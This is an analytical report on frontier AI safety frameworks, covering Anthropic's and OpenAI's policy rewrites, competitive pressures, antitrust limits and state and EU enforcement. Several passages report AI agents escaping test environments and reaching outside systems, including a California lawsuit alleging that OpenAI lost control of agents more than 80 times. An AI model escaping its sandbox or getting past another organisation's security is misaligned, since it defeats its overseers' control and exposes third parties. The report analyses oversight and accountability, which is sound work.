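Anthropic explained many of its changes when it rewrote its policy in February 2026, although the new text gives no reason for removing nuclear and radiological weapons. The main changes, as described by Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, were these:

| Subject | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | An implied pledge to pause training and deployment | No general pledge to pause |
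| More capable future models | Tiers of required safeguards for two levels ahead | A recommendation that developers make a strong argument for safety |
| Theft of model weights by governments | A commitment to stronger security at higher levels | A recommendation to the industry |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Included | Removed |
| Public reporting | Mainly system cards | Also Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of non-binding goals |

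Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added another. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report if a major part of the case for proceeding is that rivals' models are just as dangerous.

Anthropic gave three reasons for separating its own plans from its advice to the industry. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that the company supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Third, some of the stronger safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. The research organisation RAND describes its highest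 security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

According to Williams and Freund, the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

The earlier pledge was always conditional. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic would also press the US government to act. Many readers still thought the pledge was binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for failing to correct them.

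They defend the rewrite by comparing Anthropic's three options. Keeping the pledge and pausing would have meant falling behind. Keeping the pledge and using the exception would have tempted the company to understate how much risk it was adding. The third option was to drop the pledge and explain why, which they prefer because they consider honest limits better than promises a company will not keep.

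Critics reply that the pledge was useful even if Anthropic might have broken it, because breaking it would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulation. They argue that there would be less alarm if Anthropic called the danger unacceptable in a Risk Report but justified going ahead. They add that other companies may copy the weaker promises without the new reports. Williams and Freund take these objections seriously and think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval for releasing very capable models.

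The defence is convincing for security standards that no company can yet meet. It is weaker for the pause, because Anthropic can always stop training a model, however much it would lose by doing so. Anthropic's history also supports firm requirements. The company says its old policy led it to build better filters, because staff had to treat safeguards as a condition of launch.

Anthropic's record since February is more encouraging. It met its non-binding goal for automated red-teaming early, and in November it postponed a major training run although no clause required it to. But because the delay was voluntary, outsiders have little basis for predicting what the company will do next time.

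Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that could dramatically accelerate research. If it has clear evidence that no rival will soon match such a model, it would delay as needed to contain the risk, until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make a strong case for the model's safety, Anthropic must match their protection.

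In a close race with one careless competitor, neither promise applies. Evidence about every rival would also be hard to get. If Anthropic had an independent 80% chance of getting evidence about each of five rivals, it would have evidence about all five only 33% of the time (0.8^5). Anthropic accepts that it will often not know whether either situation applies.

### When a rival releases a risky model

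OpenAI's framework has an exception for competition too. If another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of danger. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

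Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were divided over the revised framework. Several experts praised the company for publishing the update voluntarily.

The public acknowledgement is valuable because OpenAI could not use the exception quietly without breaking its own rule. But the condition that OpenAI stay "more protective" than its rival can be easy to meet if the rival is careless. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 99% of dangerous requests and the rival's stop 50%. OpenAI could weaken its filters to stop only 60% and still meet the condition. It could also argue that the overall risk had barely changed, since attackers would choose the rival's model anyway. If several other companies reasoned the same way, the least careful developer would lower the standard for all of them, and attackers would have many weakly protected models to choose from.

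Competitors can also affect OpenAI's ordinary decisions, because its Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework does not require OpenAI to announce publicly when this affects the group's judgment.

Anthropic's version 3.0 has a clause that works in the opposite direction. If a rival adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to do so. This encourages improvement, but it is closer to a stated aim than a promise, and Anthropic will not necessarily delay a model to achieve it.

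### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to bring its newer safeguards together across training and deployment. It gave no date. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the rewrite was already in progress. By early December, OpenAI had not published a new version.

OpenAI continued to rely on the old text. When it designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, it linked to the April 2025 framework. Eight days later, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that the company would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard, "as required per our preparedness framework".

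The delay leaves OpenAI's practice stricter than its framework in some respects. The company now reviews a model's alignment before wide internal use and expects safety cases for training, but it announced these measures in separate posts and guidelines, so it could relax them without amending the framework. The framework also still lacks a general standard for safeguards at the Critical level. OpenAI has described how it protects Astra, but that does not establish what it would require of a more dangerous successor.

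There is a reasonable case for OpenAI taking time, since a standard written during an emergency might soon need replacing. But if its practices are settled enough to use every day, it could publish them as interim rules.

One critic wants the new framework to have a different limit on self-improvement. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes OpenAI's Critical threshold as too permissive, hard to measure and open to evasion. It recommends a halt once a model's time horizon, as measured by an independent body, exceeds two months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. This rule would be easier to check than OpenAI's, but METR has already struggled to find tasks hard enough to establish an upper limit on the best models' time horizons.

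### Why developers say they cannot act alone

Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. OpenAI has made similar arguments. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote that commercial and national incentives "are hard to escape" and called for an international body that could coordinate a slowdown.

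A simple game with invented numbers shows the problem. Two developers must each decide whether to pause. If both pause, each gains 3 points, and if both continue, each gains 1. If only one pauses, it gains nothing and its rival gains 4. Each developer therefore does better by continuing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer a joint pause to a race. A penalty of 2 points for continuing would make pausing the better choice. A developer that continued while its rival paused would then gain 2 points instead of 4, which is less than the 3 it would gain by pausing too.

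Real developers face this choice repeatedly, so they can also reward a rival's restraint with restraint of their own. This works only if they can see what the rival is doing, which is a practical reason to publish safety measures.

The argument is weaker for safeguards that place little burden on a developer. Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections on its own and judged the burden reasonable. OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed work in 2026 without waiting for an agreement, although a pause of a few weeks sets a developer back much less than a pause of a year. Every developer that considers itself more responsible than its competitors can also make the argument, and if all of them rely on it, none will pause.

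By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind had expressed support for a coordinated pause or slowdown. The Future of Life Institute points out that each wanted rivals in several countries to stop at the same time under verifiable terms, and that no company had committed to move first.

### Shared standards and competition law

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) makes a more specific proposal. It argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would change as human abilities and confidence in safety grew. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards at each threshold before continuing.

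The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an analysis from the news site ai-today.org. Developers would use perplexity and other tests to decide when a check was due. If several companies applied the same rule consistently, each would know what its competitors had to do before going further.

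OpenAI has not specified the first threshold or what evidence would pass the monitoring check. The ai-today.org analysis adds that an agreement would need to name who reviews the evidence and who can require a pause. Downes (2026) dismisses the proposal in a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, as a fancy way of admitting that there are no limits. That is too harsh for an opening proposal, since companies could negotiate the missing details. Until they do, the proposal remains a recommendation to others, the weakest of the four grades.

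Competition law makes such negotiations risky. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Developers can probably share research on jailbreaks or agree on a common test with little difficulty. An agreement about when to stop training or hold back a product is legally riskier, because it limits what competitors offer their customers, as a cartel does.

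A good safety motive may not be enough to defend an agreement between competitors under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because it amounted to a claim that competition itself was harmful. AI developers could try to distinguish their case by showing that they were setting a technical safety standard and still competing on price and quality. Their legal position would be stronger if an independent body wrote the standard through an open process and each company decided separately whether to adopt it, but this would also make it easier for a company to refuse.

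Lehane wants frontier developers to start building voluntary standards "with or without government support", but does not discuss the antitrust problem. He also asks Congress for mandatory rules, which would largely avoid that problem because companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with one another. But a US law would not bind every foreign competitor, so American developers could still argue that they were being asked to slow down alone.

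## How the standards are enforced

A rule can be enforced only if someone can find out when a developer breaks it and the breach has a consequence. Many safety commitments lack one or the other. Outsiders had no way to know that Anthropic's bioweapons filters were off for contractors for eleven months, so nobody could hold the company to its policy during that time. Anyone can see that six of the companies that signed the Seoul commitments are missing from METR's list of published frameworks, but the commitments carry no penalty.

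### Staff who report a breach

Employees can often spot a breach long before an auditor or regulator. Anthropic's October 2024 policy let its employees report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the board if the report concerned that officer. Anthropic promised to protect them from retaliation, investigate their reports and tell the board about serious cases. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. But the reports stay inside the company, so the system works only if its leaders want to hear about breaches.

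California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) bans retaliation against employees who report safety concerns. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025), large developers must also tell staff about their rights, set up an anonymous reporting channel and keep whistleblowers informed of what happens to their reports.

According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, the whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address critical safety incidents. They may take their concerns to the state attorney general or federal regulators. An engineer on another team who noticed a disabled filter might not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law.

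Whistleblowers can sue, but they can win only injunctions and attorneys' fees, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). A court could order a company to stop retaliating, but under this provision it could not compensate an employee for lost pay or shares. This gap is serious because shares can make up much of an employee's wealth in this industry.

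### Boards and safety teams

Directors can reverse a decision or replace the chief executive, which ordinary staff cannot do. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI presents important changes in the framework to the board's Safety and Security Committee and the board of its Irish subsidiary, then publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days. It also reassesses the framework at least once a year. OpenAI promises to write and carry out a corrective plan if it finds that it has not followed the EU's Code of Practice, but it does not promise to publish the plan, so outsiders may never learn of the breach.

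California also has some influence over OpenAI's governance. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, negotiated concessions meant to ensure that "safety will be prioritized", according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). A coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups has since asked Bonta to revisit the deal. Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) reports that the coalition based its request on evidence of governance failures from the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

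Boards depend on what management and safety staff tell them, so how a company organises its safety staff also matters. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the report and OpenAI's response. The newspaper said OpenAI had divided the team's work by subject among senior staff in existing teams, as part of streamlining before selling shares to the public. Nobody appeared to have lost their job.

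OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. Constantin points out that both sides agree that responsibility for the dangers is divided among different people, but disagree about whether this means the team has been disbanded.

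The change could improve enforcement, since specialists may understand their own subject more deeply and Jain can still compare risks across subjects. It could also weaken enforcement, since a danger that falls between two subjects, such as a model that uses its hacking skill to escape a test, could get less attention. The *Frontier Governance Framework* sets no minimum size or structure for safety teams, so even disbanding a safety team entirely would not obviously have violated it.

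### What the laws require

SB 53 makes some of a developer's own rules legally binding. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025), a large frontier developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework. Breaking the framework is a civil violation. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

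New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes a similar approach. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the state amended the act in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's. The two laws differ mainly in who enforces them. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write detailed rules. Davis Polk's *New York Joins California* adds that the state attorney general will enforce some of the duties.

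The EU enforces these standards less directly. The EU AI Act sets duties for companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, and a company can sign the Code of Practice to show how it meets those duties. A signatory that ignores its own framework therefore weakens its evidence that it obeys the act.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
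| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025 for the duties, August 2026 for fines |
| Duty | Publish a framework and comply with it | Publish a framework, under rules close to California's | Assess and reduce severe risks; signatories of the code do this through a framework |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, rising to $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
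| Enforcer | Attorney general | Department of Financial Services and attorney general | European Commission |

The New York penalties come from AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*, and the EU ones from Article 101 of the AI Act.

California's $1 million penalty is small for the companies it covers. The law's duties for large developers apply only above $500 million in annual revenue, so the penalty is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest of them. If a court counted each day of a breach as a separate violation, an eleven-month breach could cost about $330 million. The EU's maximum fine rises with a company's turnover, so a developer with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined $600 million for a single breach.

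Detection is also difficult in California, because the state relies heavily on what developers report. Besides reporting critical incidents, large developers must every three months send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, according to National Law Review. An early version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee records that lawmakers dropped this requirement to satisfy opponents.

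Illinois's governor signed a law on 6 July 2026 that requires large developers to pay for an independent audit every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). It is the first state law of its kind. The audits and the duty to have a framework both begin in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Sources disagree about whether New York requires audits. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says lawmakers removed the audit requirement from the RAISE Act after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. The Springfield Business Journal says the state requires one audit, when a developer first becomes large enough for the law to apply.

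The Illinois auditors will check whether companies follow their own frameworks. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, but TechNet, an industry group, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The objection is fair when a company's promises are vague, since an auditor cannot establish whether a risk was "acceptable" if the company never defined the word. However, this is a better argument for clearer frameworks than for having no audits.

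### Which of OpenAI's promises are legally binding

OpenAI has designated the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its official framework under California law. The same document is the public summary of the framework it maintains under the EU code. The *Preparedness Framework*, which contains OpenAI's best-known promises, is separate and voluntary. Some important differences affect what a regulator could enforce:

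| Subject | *Frontier Governance Framework* | *Preparedness Framework* |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Models that meet the legal definitions | Does not depend on legal thresholds for computing power |
| Use inside OpenAI | Covered in some cases, when a model might get around oversight | Requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use of a model rated High in cybersecurity |
| Unacceptable risk | OpenAI will not deploy the model without further safeguards | At the Critical level, OpenAI will halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
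| Harmful manipulation | Covered, although OpenAI's methods are at an early stage | Removed in 2025 |

OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level is the clearest example. The legal document allows OpenAI to approve "continued development" when the remaining risk is acceptable, which implies that development should otherwise stop, but it does not repeat the explicit promise. If OpenAI broke that promise, California might be unable to penalise the company for violating its official framework.

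The boundary between the two documents is not perfectly clear. OpenAI writes that they "together describe OpenAI's practices", and the legal document refers readers to the voluntary one for how the company governs deployment. A lawyer could argue that this makes some of the voluntary text binding. Even a promise that appears only in a voluntary document can have legal consequences, because SB 53 prohibits misleading statements about compliance and consumer protection law applies to what companies tell the public.

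### What governments have done so far

The Hugging Face incident was the first major test of these laws. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, reports that the incident fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules. On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Under the proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The legislative session was almost over, and it was unclear whether lawmakers had time to act.

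On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general turned to older laws, writing to OpenAI that it might have violated consumer protection and data privacy statutes. They told it to preserve evidence, including any staff complaints about the safety of its tests, and to protect whistleblowers. They also asked it to stop internal tests that prompt models to carry out advanced hacking until it could show it could run them safely.

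That last request shows how enforcement can conflict with a safety framework. OpenAI needs tests of advanced hacking to determine whether a model has reached the Critical level, and it continued to assess Astra's hacking ability that month. A complete ban on such tests would have prevented another such escape, but OpenAI would have known less about a model it was preparing to release. Requiring proof that the testing environment was secure would have addressed the danger more precisely.

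California subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September as part of an investigation into the incident, according to the state Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers the community.

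The state alleges that OpenAI told the public its experiments were strictly controlled, but did not follow its own internal policies and missed signs that its agents had escaped. It adds that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

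OpenAI said the lawsuit appeared to "single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). This objection has some force, because Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had reached outside systems. If prosecutors mainly pursue companies that disclose their failures, others will have a reason to look less carefully for their own. But the objection does not address the claim that OpenAI misled the public about its precautions, and the state also alleges that OpenAI withheld details investigators needed.

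The case is at an early stage, and these claims remain allegations. If the state wins, a court could order OpenAI to change how it tests models and pay civil penalties. Such an order could be far more demanding than anything OpenAI has promised.

The federal government's position is less clear. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* cites reports that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to step up an investigation of OpenAI and other developers. At the same time, companies were starting to adopt President Trump's safety framework, which relies on self-regulation.

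### Private lawsuits, investors and customers

SB 53 does not allow private citizens to sue a developer for breaking its framework. In November 2026, four organisations, including the consumer group Public Citizen, instead sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent harm from systems they do not understand, and cites warnings from the companies' leaders as evidence.

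The lawsuit could reach companies whose frameworks promise very little, because it does not depend on a breach of a specific commitment. But private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property, which may be difficult when most of the harm they fear lies in the future. A judge may also be reluctant to decide how a whole industry should develop its products.

Investors can punish a developer by selling its shares or refusing to fund it. Companies that sell shares to the public must also disclose their risks, and investors can sue if they are misled. In November, Anthropic warned in its share-offering documents that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what the entire insurance industry could cover. This gives investors a reason to care about safeguards, because Anthropic might have to bear losses that another company could insure against.

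Shareholders can lose no more than they invested. If a company worth $500 billion caused $5 trillion in damage, its owners would bear at most a tenth of the cost. They would therefore have too little financial reason to prevent the worst disasters. Investors may also oppose safety work because it delays products. According to a disputed Financial Times report, OpenAI reorganised its preparedness work to get ready for a share sale.

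Customers can penalise a developer more quickly by moving to another supplier. They can judge problems that affect them directly, such as a model deleting their files, but they have little way of knowing how a developer tests unreleased models. Watchdog groups help by reading frameworks and system cards closely and publicising possible breaches. Even so, customers may prefer a model with weaker safeguards if it refuses fewer of their requests.

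### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. At that level, the *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project found no sign of these safeguards and argued that California's SB 53, which had taken effect the month before, made the requirement legally binding.

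OpenAI replied that the safeguards were unnecessary because the model lacked long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It gave this explanation in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which it published with the model, and wrote that it had recently noticed that its framework was "ambiguous". The framework could seem to require the safeguards for every model rated High in cybersecurity, but OpenAI had meant to require them only for models that also had long-range autonomy.

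If the framework did require safeguards against misalignment, OpenAI probably did not have them, and on this point the system card supports the Midas Project. OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of its coding models for five months, but it reviewed actions only after they had happened. It acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on the risks of internal deployment.

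The dispute therefore depends on whether OpenAI's reading of its framework is right and whether the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI's position on the first question is weak. A company that writes a broader rule than it intended should correct the rule before relying on the narrower version. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. OpenAI promised to clarify the wording in a later version but has not yet done so.

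On the second question, OpenAI had no robust test of long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already had the world's top scores on benchmarks of autonomous work. OpenAI also treated its uncertainty inconsistently. It rated the model High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level, but it treated the lack of evidence for long-range autonomy as a reason not to apply safeguards. If it had been equally cautious about both abilities, it would have needed the safeguards even under its own interpretation.

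OpenAI can fairly respond that the model had shown no tendency to sabotage research or escape, and that the company's monitoring suggested a low risk. That makes the release less alarming, but OpenAI may still have broken its own rule. A framework is of little use if a developer can skip a required safeguard whenever it believes the model is safe enough.

California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no official finding on the release is publicly known. To win a case, the state would have had to prove that the disputed rule was part of OpenAI's legally required framework at the time. OpenAI did not publish its separate *Frontier Governance Framework* until May.

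The argument resumed after the Hugging Face incident. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, argued that a model that had operated independently for days clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI might answer that the safeguards apply to large-scale internal deployment and that the models were still in testing. If so, the company could comply with its framework while testing dangerous models without the safeguards it requires for large-scale internal deployment.

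Johnston and other experts also thought the models had reached the Critical level, which would have required OpenAI to halt their development. Johnston conceded that the wording left room for doubt because it requires attacks on flaws "of all severity levels". When Nolan asked whether the models met the standard, OpenAI did not answer directly but referred to its continuing review. The Midas Project could identify a possible breach and embarrass the company, but it could not make OpenAI hand over evidence or accept an outside decision.

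### Whether legal force leads developers to promise less

Johnston described SB 53 as a law that lets a developer choose its own safety plan and change it as needed, as long as the developer follows the plan and is honest about it. This gives developers a reason to choose plans that are easy to comply with.

Suppose a public promise brings a developer goodwill worth 5 units, and there is a 10% chance the developer will break it. If breaking it would damage the developer's reputation by 20 units, the expected loss is 2 units and the promise is worth making. If fines and lawsuits raise the total loss to 100 units, the expected loss is 10 units, and the developer does better by promising nothing. Larger penalties make developers more likely to keep their promises, but can also lead them to make fewer.

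Some developers' actions fit this prediction. Anthropic replaced several firm requirements with recommendations in February 2026, the month after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI's separate legal framework, published in May, omits the explicit promise to halt development at the Critical level. The timing does not prove that the law caused either change. Anthropic gave other reasons for its rewrite, such as ambiguous thresholds and competition, and developers had begun to weaken some of their promises before the law took effect. OpenAI also kept its voluntary framework instead of cutting all its commitments to the legal minimum.

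OpenAI dropped persuasion from its voluntary framework, but legal requirements later led it to cover harmful manipulation in its published rules. The company has also asked California to regulate models in training, which would increase its own legal duties. It may have done so partly because a law would also bind its competitors.

Lawmakers can reduce developers' incentive to promise less by deciding some of the content of their frameworks. If the law requires every large developer to monitor models during tests, a company cannot avoid the duty by leaving it out of its framework. New York's new office could use its rulemaking power to set such requirements, but it would need enough technical knowledge to keep them up to date.

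Companies should be able to revise their frameworks openly, but be held to the published text until they do. Weakening the frameworks' legal force would be a poor alternative. Companies might then make more ambitious promises, but the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute shows how easily a developer can reinterpret a promise when nobody else has the authority to decide what it means.
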